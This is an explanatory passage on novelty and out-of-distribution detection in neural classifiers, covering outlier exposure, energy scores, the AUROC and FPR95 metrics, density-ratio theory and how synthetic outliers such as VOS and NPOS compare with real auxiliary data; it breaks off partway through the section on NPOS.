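# Can synthetic outliers replace real auxiliary data in novelty detection?

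## Training a detector to recognize what it has not seen

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input is the kind of data a model was trained on. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one class on a fixed list. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles will label even a photograph of a staircase as one of those ten, such as a truck or a frog. A novelty detector adds a score for how different the input looks from the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the input to a person or uses a cautious default instead of classifying it.

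An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the model learned to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. In practice, OOD nearly always means that the input's true class is not one the model learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier. A blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ID for that classifier, because it still shows a dog. A change only in style or quality is called covariate shift.

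One way to improve a detector is to train the model on examples of things that do not belong. These outliers can be real images or texts, or an algorithm can generate them. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), who propose a synthetic method in *VOS*, argue that a sufficiently diverse set of real outliers can be prohibitive to obtain, and that anything overlapping with the ID classes must then be removed. If synthetic outliers worked as well, most of that labour would be unnecessary.

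### Why an ordinary classifier is confident about strange inputs

A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence. The network has no output for "none of these". The closest equivalent is an even spread, such as a third each for three classes, but softmax rarely produces one because exponentials turn small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

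Ordinary training does not correct this because the usual loss depends only on ID examples, and the network extrapolates everywhere else. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on three two-dimensional Gaussian clusters and found that it was overconfident in regions far from all three. They also give the example of an object detector for driving scenes that made an overconfident prediction about a moose.

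*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem occurs in a large family of networks, those whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The logits in that region change at fixed rates that differ from class to class, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. Rescaling the softmax afterwards does not prevent this.

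Hein and colleagues note, though, that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded. The theorem also does not rule out preventing high confidence far from the data by changing the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

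### The softmax score and the energy score

High confidence on noise is tolerable if confidence on real digits is higher still. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the digit had the higher confidence in about 90% of digit-and-noise pairs. Their maximum-softmax score is the baseline in nearly every later paper. It is the negative of the largest class probability, so a higher score means a more unusual input. The score can fail badly when unusual inputs are close to the training data. When a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text was tested on weblogs, the newspaper text had the higher confidence in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

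Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score from the same logits. Writing zₖ for the logit of class k, the energy of an input in its simplest form is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and a higher energy marks a stranger input. The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy keeps their overall level. Suppose that one input gets the logits (10, 2, 1) and another gets (4, −4, −5). The differences are the same, so both have a confidence of 0.9995, but the energies are about −10 and −4. The level carries information because ordinary training pushes energy down on ID examples. Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of its own images and a photographed house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, and energies of −11.19 and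 −7.11.

### The outlier exposure objective

Both scores work on a network that has never met an outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training. Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to minimize

(mean over ID examples of −log f_y(x)) + λ × (mean over outliers of H(U; f(x′)))

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for x, and f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class y. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. In the second term, x′ is a training outlier and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output, calculated as the average over all classes of minus the logarithm of the class probability.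 With K classes, its minimum is log K, which it reaches only when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight of the second term is λ. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, chosen so that the effect on classification accuracy was negligible.

In an example with three classes, the network outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for an ID image of class 1 and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for an outlier. The first loss term is −log 0.70 = 0.36. The second is the average negative log of the outlier's three probabilities, which are 0.11, 3.00 and 3.00 after taking negative logs, or 2.03. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.36 + 0.5 × 2.03 ≈ 1.37. At this stage the maximum-softmax score ranks the two inputs in the wrong order, because the network is more confident about the outlier.

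The slope of the second term with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus one third. The slopes here are +0.57, −0.28 and −0.28, so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two. Suppose that after some steps the outlier's output is (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and the image's output is unchanged. The second term is then 1.11, close to its minimum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, and the total is 0.91. The confidence is 0.70 for the image and 0.40 for the outlier, so the image correctly ranks higher.

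In the 2018 experiments, networks trained on one set of outliers also got better at detecting outliers from separate datasets. Across those datasets, the chance that a random novel input received a higher outlier score than a random CIFAR-10 image rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. It rose from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, and from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup posts. A classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers.

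OE does not directly constrain the energy score, since adding a constant to every logit shifts the energy but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the second term with two penalties on the energy, one for ID examples with energy above a chosen margin and one for outliers with energy below a second margin.

### Three sources of training outliers

Nothing in the objective depends on where x′ came from.

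Real auxiliary data are collected images or texts that do not overlap with the in-distribution classes or with the outliers used in testing. For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. Training with 50,000 of those images worked almost as well as training with more of them.

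Feature-space outliers are vectors in a network's internal representation, with no corresponding images. *VOS* fits a Gaussian distribution to each in-distribution class's vectors in the network's second-to-last layer, then samples outliers from that distribution's low-probability edges. It needs no outside data.

Generated outliers are complete images or texts from a generative model, so a person can inspect them. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) makes outlier images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step.

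At the same time as OE, Hein and colleagues arrived at a very similar loss but used cruder synthetic outliers, made from smoothed random noise and scrambled training images. They preferred noise because using it doesn't require assuming what novel inputs look like.

### Measuring detection

The two usual metrics are AUROC and FPR95, which a hypothetical detector can illustrate. It scores 20 ID inputs and 20 OOD inputs, giving higher scores to more unusual inputs. Ten of the ID inputs score 5 and the other ten score 20. Eighteen of the OOD inputs score 90 and the other two score 10.

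AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input, so guessing gives 50%. The 20 OOD and 20 ID inputs here form 400 pairs. Eighteen of the OOD inputs score above every ID input, which accounts for 360 pairs. The other two score above only the ten ID inputs with a score of 5, which adds 20. The AUROC is therefore 380/400, or 95%.

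FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its value depends on which group counts as positive.

| Convention | Threshold | Error counted | FPR95 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD is positive | Catches at least 95% of OOD inputs (just below 10) | ID inputs flagged as novel | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| ID is positive | Accepts at least 95% of ID inputs (just above 20) | OOD inputs accepted as familiar | 2 of 20, or 10% |

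The same detector on the same data can have an FPR95 of 50% or 10%, depending on which of two conventions is used. The 2018 OE paper measures the share of ID inputs that raise false alarms when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Liu and colleagues measure the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Many later papers do the same, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted a number of papers by convention and found that they cite one another while switching between the two without saying so. The convention may also have changed between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution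 detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) list the first version among the works that treat ID as positive, while version 1.5 treats OOD as positive.

FPR95 values can be compared within a paper but generally not across papers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 9.5% and Liu and colleagues report 8.53%. These similar figures don't show a successful replication, because they measure opposite errors and come from different test sets.

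AUROC is safer in this respect, because swapping the positive group and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. But a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, an earlier method that builds on the softmax score, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%, but it missed 51% of the house numbers at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. AUROC and FPR95 can also rank methods differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of textures, the energy score did better than the softmax score on FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but worse on AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

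Results also depend on the test outliers. Benchmarks sort them into near-OOD, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which resemble it only slightly. *OpenOOD* (2022) defined near-OOD sets as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also differing obviously in style. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the benchmark's later version 1.5 puts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects in 200 classes) in the near group. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

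ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other classes are close to them in meaning. They instead grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. "Near" on ImageNet thus partly means "difficult for the methods of 2023", so a kind of outlier that helps on near-OOD test sets for CIFAR may not help on those for ImageNet.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

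A claim that synthetic outliers can replace real ones may mean that a detector does better with them than with no outliers, or that it does as well with them as with real ones. The evidence for these two claims is different. If a detector has an AUROC of 80% without outliers, 85% with synthetic ones and 95% with real ones, the synthetic outliers are worth using when nothing else is available, but they close a third of the gap between no outliers and real ones.

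Much of the literature on synthesis tests only the weaker claim, that synthetic outliers are better than none. The main object-detection experiment in *VOS* used everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC as the ID data and MS-COCO as the source of OOD images. The method reached an AUROC of 88.7%, against 83.7% for the energy score on an ordinary network. This is good evidence that its synthetic outliers are better than none, but none of the competing methods used real outliers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the synthetic ones match a collected set. The 2018 OE paper did include a three-way comparison, in which real images beat samples from a generative adversarial network.

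The stronger claim, that synthetic outliers can replace real ones, is harder to test fairly because the result depends on which real outliers are used for comparison. A poor real set is too easy to match. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when CIFAR-10 served as its outliers. A real set that shares classes with the test outliers is unfairly hard to match, because the detector has already trained on classes that are meant to be new to it. Zhang and colleagues found this overlap in the first edition of OpenOOD. For the CIFAR benchmarks in version 1.5, they built a set of training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appears among the test outliers.

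*VOS* trains on its synthetic vectors with its own energy-based loss, so a table comparing it with OE reflects differences in both the loss and the source of outliers. To isolate the effect of the source, an experiment has to change only the outliers x′ and keep the network, loss, score and test sets the same.

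## What a set of training outliers can teach, in theory

Even when an experiment changes only the outliers, its result depends on both the information in the outliers and how much of it a particular network learns. One way to separate these is to imagine a perfect learner, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. Any mistake this learner makes comes from the outlier set.

### The ideal detector is a ratio of densities

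Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of ID examples and outliers, and let q(x) be its estimate of the probability that an input x is ID. Write p_in(x) for the density of the ID data at x and p_out(x) for the density of the training outliers. With the cross-entropy loss, the expected loss at x is proportional to

−p_in(x) log q(x) − p_out(x) log(1 − q(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives the best possible output:

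q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

The ideal classifier therefore flags x as novel when p_out(x) is larger than p_in(x). The task fixes p_in, so choosing outliers means choosing p_out. The formula is the same whether the outliers are real or synthetic, so a synthetic set with the same density as a real one would fully replace it.

In theory, the number of training outliers doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95. Using ten outliers per ID example instead of one multiplies p_out by ten, which moves the boundary towards the ID data. But Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the ranking of inputs stays the same, and both metrics depend only on that ranking.

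### A one-dimensional example

Let the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outlier set A lies close to the ID data. Half of its points come from a normal distribution centred on −3.5 and half from one centred on 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The points in outlier set B are uniformly distributed between −20 and 20.

For positive x, the left half of set A contributes almost nothing, and the two densities are equal where x²/2 = 2(x − 3.5)². The solutions are x = 7/3 and x = 7, so the ideal classifier flags only inputs whose distance from zero is between 7/3 and 7. Set B has a constant density of 1/40, and the ID density falls below that at x = 2.35. The table adds two variations on these sets.

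| Training outliers | Distances from zero flagged as novel | ID data rejected | Decision at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the data | 2.33 to 7 | 2.0% | Accept |
| B, uniform | 2.35 to 20 | 1.9% | Reject |
| A with its standard deviations widened to 1 | Above 1.95 | 5.1% | Reject |
| Half A, half B | 2.34 to 20 | 1.9% | Reject |

Sets A and B lead to almost the same results on the ID data and on inputs just outside them, but to opposite decisions at x = 10. With set A, the odds there are about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of ID. The ID density and set A's density are both tiny at that distance, but set A's is far smaller because its outliers have a narrower spread than the ID data.

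This may explain the common view that synthetic outliers help near the training data but miss the truly unexpected. Closeness alone doesn't cause the problem, though. If set A keeps its centres and only gets wider, the ideal classifier flags everything beyond 1.95, but it also rejects more ID data. Real data can have the same problem, since a collection of wolf photographs could act like set A for a classifier of dog breeds. Set B contains nothing beyond 20, so its ideal classifier also misses some outliers, such as x = 25.

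### What outlier exposure estimates

A network trained with OE has no output for "novel", so its ideal solution is slightly different. Write c_y(x) for the probability of class y if x is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal OE network with K classes outputs

f_y(x) = q(x) × c_y(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

This output blends the ordinary classifier's class probabilities with a uniform distribution. If q(x) is 0.6 and the class probabilities are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the confidence is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.67. Confidence can therefore fall because x resembles the training outliers or because its class is unclear. Because of the second effect, OE can still detect some novel inputs in regions the outlier set doesn't cover. At x = 10 with set A, q(x) is almost 1, so the output is nearly the same as the ordinary classifier's, and OE detects the input only if that classifier is unsure.

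The blend can also make detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side gives each country equal probability. If the training outliers are poker chips, the best prediction for them is the same, and the OE score can't separate them from coins photographed on the common side, although a separate ID-versus-outlier classifier easily could.

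The ideal solution to Liu and colleagues' energy-based loss ranks inputs by q(x) alone rather than by a blend, so it depends more on the choice of outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained several detectors on the same real outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the methods that used outliers accepted between 18.4% and 19.6% of novel images, averaged over five combinations of datasets, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. With the outliers fixed, the choice of loss therefore made little difference on average, though there were large differences on single test sets. In one experiment, the researchers trained an ID-versus-outlier output alongside the classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the outliers. That output accepted only 0.04% of held-out OpenImages photographs but 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, more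 than the 60.4% accepted by the ordinary classifier, which was trained without outliers.

### A trained network extrapolates in its own way

The one-dimensional example doesn't show that a neural network trained on set A would accept x = 10. For positive x, the ideal log-odds in favour of ID are

log(p_in(x) / p_out(x)) = 1.5x² − 14x + 24.5

This curve falls until x = 4.67, then rises and crosses above zero again at x = 7. Only about 1% of the outliers on the right lie beyond the turning point, and about one in a trillion lies beyond 7. A realistic training sample therefore contains almost no evidence of the turn.

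In one dimension, the output of a ReLU network is made up of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. The ideal curve slopes steeply downwards at x = 3.5, where the outliers are densest. A network that continued in that direction would reject x = 10 with high confidence, so its extrapolation would fix the flaw in the ideal classifier.

The same linearity can also cause errors. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input eventually drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100%. An OE network can be that confident only in one of its known classes, so it accepts the input once scaled far enough, whatever outliers it was trained on. An ID-versus-outlier network can instead become certain that the input is an outlier, but in many dimensions it may do this in some directions and become certain that the input is in-distribution in others.

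For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues propose training the model to have low confidence on noise, using the point with the highest loss near each noise sample instead of the sample itself. Each synthetic outlier then covers a small region rather than a single point. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that training on the noise samples alone would take many of them to cover the space of possible outliers. Hein and colleagues report that their method greatly reduces confidence far from the data, while test error stays about the same.

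### Why uniform outliers fail in high dimensions

Set B's advantage in one dimension, where it does almost no harm near the data and covers everything out to 20, disappears as dimensions are added. Suppose each coordinate of an ID input follows the same normal distribution as before, and each coordinate of an outlier is uniform between −20 and 20. In one dimension, 15% of the outliers lie within 3 of zero, but in ten dimensions only about six in a billion have all their coordinates in that range.

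In a hundred dimensions, nearly all ID inputs lie at a distance of 8 to 12 from the centre, and nearly all uniform outliers lie at 100 to 130. A network can separate the training examples perfectly with a boundary anywhere in between, so the outliers give it almost no information about where the ID data end.

Even the ideal classifier puts its boundary too far out. The density-ratio formula places it at a distance of 23.5, so the classifier labels an input at 15 as ID, although ID inputs almost never occur there. A user could correct this by choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, because the ideal score still ranks inputs correctly in this example. But a real network would first have to learn that ranking from samples that almost never fall in the gap.

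Images have far more dimensions. A CIFAR photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and choosing those numbers uniformly at random produces an image that looks like static. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that scoring images by their density under the ID distribution gives the same ranking as an ideal classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform noise. They argue that separating photographs from noise gives little useful information about photographs of other things, and that this helps explain why density models often make poor novelty detectors.

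In high dimensions, a useful number of outliers must fall where novel inputs are likely to appear; a nonzero chance of sampling them everywhere isn't enough. Real photographs meet this requirement for image tasks because they are at least the same kind of input as the novel images. Feature-space methods like *VOS* try to meet it by sampling at the edges of the in-distribution classes, but researchers have to measure whether the samples land where intended.

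### When detection is learnable at all

The density-ratio argument assumes that someone has chosen p_out. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, examine what an algorithm can learn from ID data alone. They consider a family of problems, each with one ID distribution and one OOD distribution. The algorithm is trained on n labelled ID examples and is then tested on a mixture of ID and OOD data in unknown proportions.

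Detection is learnable for the family if, as n grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its class of models allows. A single bound on the gap between these two errors must hold for every problem in the family and shrink to zero as n grows. The main results depend on which problems the family contains.

| Family of problems | Result of Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| All ID and OOD distributions | Not learnable for any non-trivial class of models |
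| All pairs of distributions that do not overlap | With fully connected ReLU networks, learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Finitely many ID distributions, bounded inputs | Learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one detector can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every possible OOD distribution at once |
| ID and OOD data separated by a minimum distance | Learnable with suitable models |

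Detection can be impossible even when ID and novel data don't overlap. A detector has to accept some inputs it never saw in training, or it would reject most new ID data. The same unseen input can be a rare but legitimate ID input in one problem and the novelty in another. The training samples for the two problems can look alike, so no algorithm can get both right.

The number of possible digital images is finite, because each colour value has only 256 levels, but this helps little in practice. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible images of CIFAR size, and learnability only guarantees success as the training set grows without limit.

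The minimum-distance result is more encouraging. Fang and colleagues connect it to far-OOD tasks and note that, for inputs in a closed and bounded space, even a simple method based on distances to the nearest training examples eventually succeeds, as long as the ID classes themselves are learnable. Near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, in which case detection may not be learnable, and the paper leaves open the question of when it is feasible. In this theory, distant novelties are the easier case, which fits poorly with the idea that they are inherently hard, and a detector that misses them has a problem with its model or its training.

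Fang and colleagues exclude methods that use auxiliary outliers because they consider access to OOD data a strong assumption. But their impossibility results still apply to many of those methods, because the paper defines an algorithm as any function from an ID sample to a detector. A method that synthesizes outliers from the ID sample and then trains on them fits that definition. So does OE with a photograph collection that its designers picked before knowing which OOD data the detector would encounter, since the collection is then a fixed part of the algorithm. Neither kind of outlier set can therefore make detection work for every OOD distribution.

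An outlier set can provide a good guess about which novelties will occur. A large photograph collection contains evidence about what the world looks like. Outliers computed only from the ID data add no such evidence, and their value depends on the assumption in the sampling rule, such as that novel inputs lie just beyond the edges of the known classes. Generated images contain information from the generator's own training data, so in this respect they may be closer to a real collection than to the outliers from *VOS*.

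The impossibility results also depend on a demanding definition, uniform learnability, which requires one error bound to hold for every problem in the family. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also study non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that doesn't require the same bound for every problem. They show that several negative results become positive under this standard, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. The theory therefore doesn't show that detection is hopeless in practice, where it often works reasonably well.

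### Why diversity should help

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) addresses auxiliary outliers more directly, proving that a more diverse set leads to a lower generalization error. One step in the proof is that the detectors ideal for OOD data in general are a subset of those ideal for the auxiliary outliers. Training on the auxiliary set can therefore produce a detector that is ideal for that set but wrong elsewhere. The classifier for set A, for example, does as well as possible on its own outliers but accepts x = 10.

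Adding variety to the outliers removes some of these misleading solutions. In the one-dimensional example, replacing half of set A with uniform outliers closes the gap between 7 and 20 and hardly moves the inner boundary. In the high-dimensional example, however, uniform noise is extremely varied but gives almost no information about the edge of the data, which suggests that variety helps most when it covers inputs that could plausibly occur.

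Under the theorem, real data has no advantage in itself. According to a proof in the same paper, mixup, which blends pairs of examples, can increase diversity, so a synthetic step can improve an auxiliary set. This doesn't prove that synthesis can replace collection. A good synthetic set may be more diverse than a narrow set of photographs, but a synthesizer that only samples around known classes may produce less diversity than a broad collection offers.

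### A check on tables of data

The theory suggests that outliers should be close enough to the data to mark its edge, but it doesn't determine how close. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) surveys and compares many ways of making outliers without real ones to copy, for tabular data, where each example is a row of numbers.

One account of synthetic outliers describes two conflicting goals. The outliers should be "uninformative", meaning that they are generated with few assumptions about what real outliers look like, so that the detector can catch many kinds. They should also be "interesting", meaning that they serve their purpose well, which here is to train an accurate detector. Placing a point far from all the data requires few assumptions, but the point is trivial to classify and may even pull the boundary away from the data. A point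 just outside the data helps to place the boundary, but using it means assuming that real outliers occur there. In high dimensions, covering the whole space soon takes too many points, so most methods make some assumptions about the outliers.

Steinbuss and Böhm compared 11 generators on 16 datasets with between 5 and 166 columns and at most 1,000 rows each. Each generator normally made one artificial outlier for every ordinary training row. The detectors were three kinds of support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between groups. Two were trained to separate ordinary rows from artificial outliers. For the third, the researchers trained only on ordinary rows and used the artificial outliers to choose the settings. They trained on 70% of the ordinary rows and tested on the rest, together with either real outliers or artificial ones from each generator. They repeated every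 experiment 20 times.

Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the predicted and true labels. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The table shows eight of the generators.

| How the generator makes training outliers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Samples from a normal distribution fitted to each column separately | 0.47 |
| Adds scaled normal noise to real rows | 0.41 |
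| Draws each column's value independently from the real values | 0.39 |
| Samples within small spheres around real rows | 0.37 |
| Pushes rows at the edge of the data outwards | 0.28 |
| Samples uniformly from a box around the data | 0.26 |
| Samples beyond three standard deviations in every column | 0.11 |
| Adds uniform noise to real rows | 0.11 |

The density ratio may explain why generators that treat columns separately are at the top of the table. They produce rows whose individual values look normal but whose combinations may not, such as a very tall person with a very low weight. To separate these rows from real ones, a classifier has to learn how the columns depend on each other. It can separate most uniform outliers without learning this, because they are far from the real data. Performance with uniform outliers also fell more than with any other kind as the number of columns grew,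 which fits the high-dimensional argument.

Outliers close to the data didn't always help. Those made by adding uniform noise to real rows tied for the worst result. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that these outliers may be too close to the data, or spread unevenly around it. In the extreme case, where the outliers have the same density as the ID data, q(x) is one half everywhere and the classifier learns nothing.

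These averages probably overstate how well the detectors work in practice, because they combine tests on real outliers with tests on artificial ones. The mean score was 0.38 on artificial outliers but 0.21 on real ones. The outliers beyond three standard deviations were the easiest to detect in testing, with a score of 0.68, and among the least useful for training.

The results also varied greatly between datasets, from a mean of 0.61 on a dataset of page-layout blocks to 0.13 on one about hepatitis. In the statistical analysis, the dataset explained the most variation, followed by the generator, while the kind of support vector machine explained very little. The best generator also depended on the dataset, perhaps partly because real outliers differ in kind. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020), by the same two researchers, shows that malignant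 cases in a breast cancer dataset lie far from the benign cases and from each other. In a dataset of satellite images, diseased trees lie close together and close to the other land cover, so no single rule for placing outliers suits both datasets.

Steinbuss and Böhm therefore recommend choosing a generator to suit each task. They advise choosing the type of classifier first, based on practical needs such as whether people must be able to interpret its decisions, and then a training generator that suits both the classifier and the dataset, guided by results from similar datasets. The outliers for testing are chosen last, and should resemble real outliers if someone has a rough idea of what those will look like. Otherwise, they suggest a general method that spreads points evenly over the space, but warn that artificial outliers are often easier to detect than real ones.

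The experiments do not test whether synthetic outliers can replace real ones, because no detector trained on real outliers and the scores compare synthetic methods only with each other. Steinbuss and Böhm also left out generators based on neural networks because training them took too much computing time. The results are good evidence that the placement of synthetic outliers matters a great deal, but the experiments used small tabular datasets and support vector machines, so the same ranking may not hold for deep networks and images.

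## Where synthesized outliers lie relative to the training data

Synthesis methods differ mainly in how they position their outliers. These positions are mostly in feature space, where images of a husky and a wolf may be close together even though their pixels differ. The network learns this space during training, so the same placement rule can put outliers in different positions in different networks.

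The methods below all train an extra output to separate ID examples from outliers, so by the density-ratio argument, where the outliers lie should matter a great deal.

### VOS keeps the least likely of many draws

Write h(x) for the feature vector of an ID example x. To fit the Gaussians in VOS, Du and colleagues estimate the centre μₖ of class k as the mean of its vectors. A single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, describes how widely the vectors spread around their centres in each direction. The distance d of a vector v from the centre of class k is then given by

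d² = (v − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μₖ)

This formula measures distance relative to the spread of the ID vectors in each direction, so a step of a given length adds more to d where the vectors vary little. The Gaussian density falls as d grows.

VOS draws random vectors from the fitted Gaussian and keeps those with a density below a small threshold. Because a suitable threshold can be extremely small, the researchers set it indirectly by drawing 10,000 vectors per class and keeping the least likely one, which has the largest d. Every VOS outlier is therefore an unusual draw from the distribution fitted to the ID data.

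How unusual a synthesized outlier is depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a typical draw from the Gaussian lies at a distance d ≈ 1.2 from the centre, and the farthest of 10,000 draws lies at d ≈ 4.4, almost four times as far. The features in the VOS object detector have 1,024 dimensions, where a typical draw has d ≈ 32 and the farthest of 10,000 has only d ≈ 34.7. For everyday photographs, VOS fits the Gaussian to 1,000 training examples per class. If those examples were Gaussian, the farthest would have d ≈ 34.3, so the outlier would lie hardly farther from the centre than the most unusual training example.

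Real features need not be Gaussian, and the fit can be misleading when they aren't. If a class forms two separate clumps, VOS treats the empty space between them as the most typical region of the class, because the class's centre lies there. A few genuine members far from both clumps may also lie where VOS samples outliers.

The direct evidence of where synthesized outliers lie is a plot by Du and colleagues of the vectors for the class "person" and its outliers. The plot uses UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two, and the outliers appear near the edge of the cluster. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts distances, so the plot cannot show how far beyond the edge the outliers are.

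An experiment on the threshold gives indirect evidence about how far out synthetic outliers need to be. Keeping the ten least likely draws instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%. Distance seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because in the 1,024-dimensional Gaussian the tenth-farthest draw is at about 34.2 and the farthest at about 34.7. FPR95 also moved erratically, from 69.7% with four draws to 60.1% with eight and 76.3% with ten. The test outliers were the ordinary validation photographs with speckle noise added, so the experiment measured detection of covariate shift, not of new classes.

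Du and colleagues also kept the loss the same and replaced the outliers, with MS-COCO as the source of novel objects.

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image regions without a labelled object, in three variants | 63.5% to 77.3% |
| ID vectors with Gaussian noise added | 68.0% |
| ID vectors with noise trained to push them away from the ID data | 66.7% |
| Vectors of pure Gaussian noise | 86.0% |
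| VOS | 88.7% |

The energy score on an ordinary network reached 83.7%, so training with the outliers in the first three rows gave worse results than training without any. Du and colleagues attribute the poor result for unlabelled regions to their closeness to the ID data. They describe pure noise as relatively simple and less able to shape the boundary, but on this test it came within three points of VOS and gave nearly half of VOS's gain over the ordinary network, without being fitted to any class.

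### NPOS starts from isolated examples

To avoid the Gaussian assumption, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, start from individual training examples. Their method, NPOS, first scales every feature vector to length 1. It then measures how isolated each vector z is by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors:

dₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is that neighbour. A large value suggests that the example lies at the edge of the data. NPOS selects the most isolated examples of each class and draws candidate outliers around each of them,

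v = h(x) + noise, with variance σ² in every dimension

For each selected example, the method keeps the candidate with the largest distance to its k-th nearest training vector. The selected examples tie the outliers to the ID data, and the variance σ² determines how far an outlier can lie from these examples.

Suppose, for example, that the training vectors lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and that k is 2. The second-nearest neighbour of 6 is at 2, a distance of 4, while for the other points this distance is at most 2, so NPOS selects 6. If the candidates around it are 5.2, 6.5 and 7.1, their distances to the second-nearest training point are 2.2, 3.5 and 4.1, so NPOS keeps 7.1, which lies beyond all the training points.

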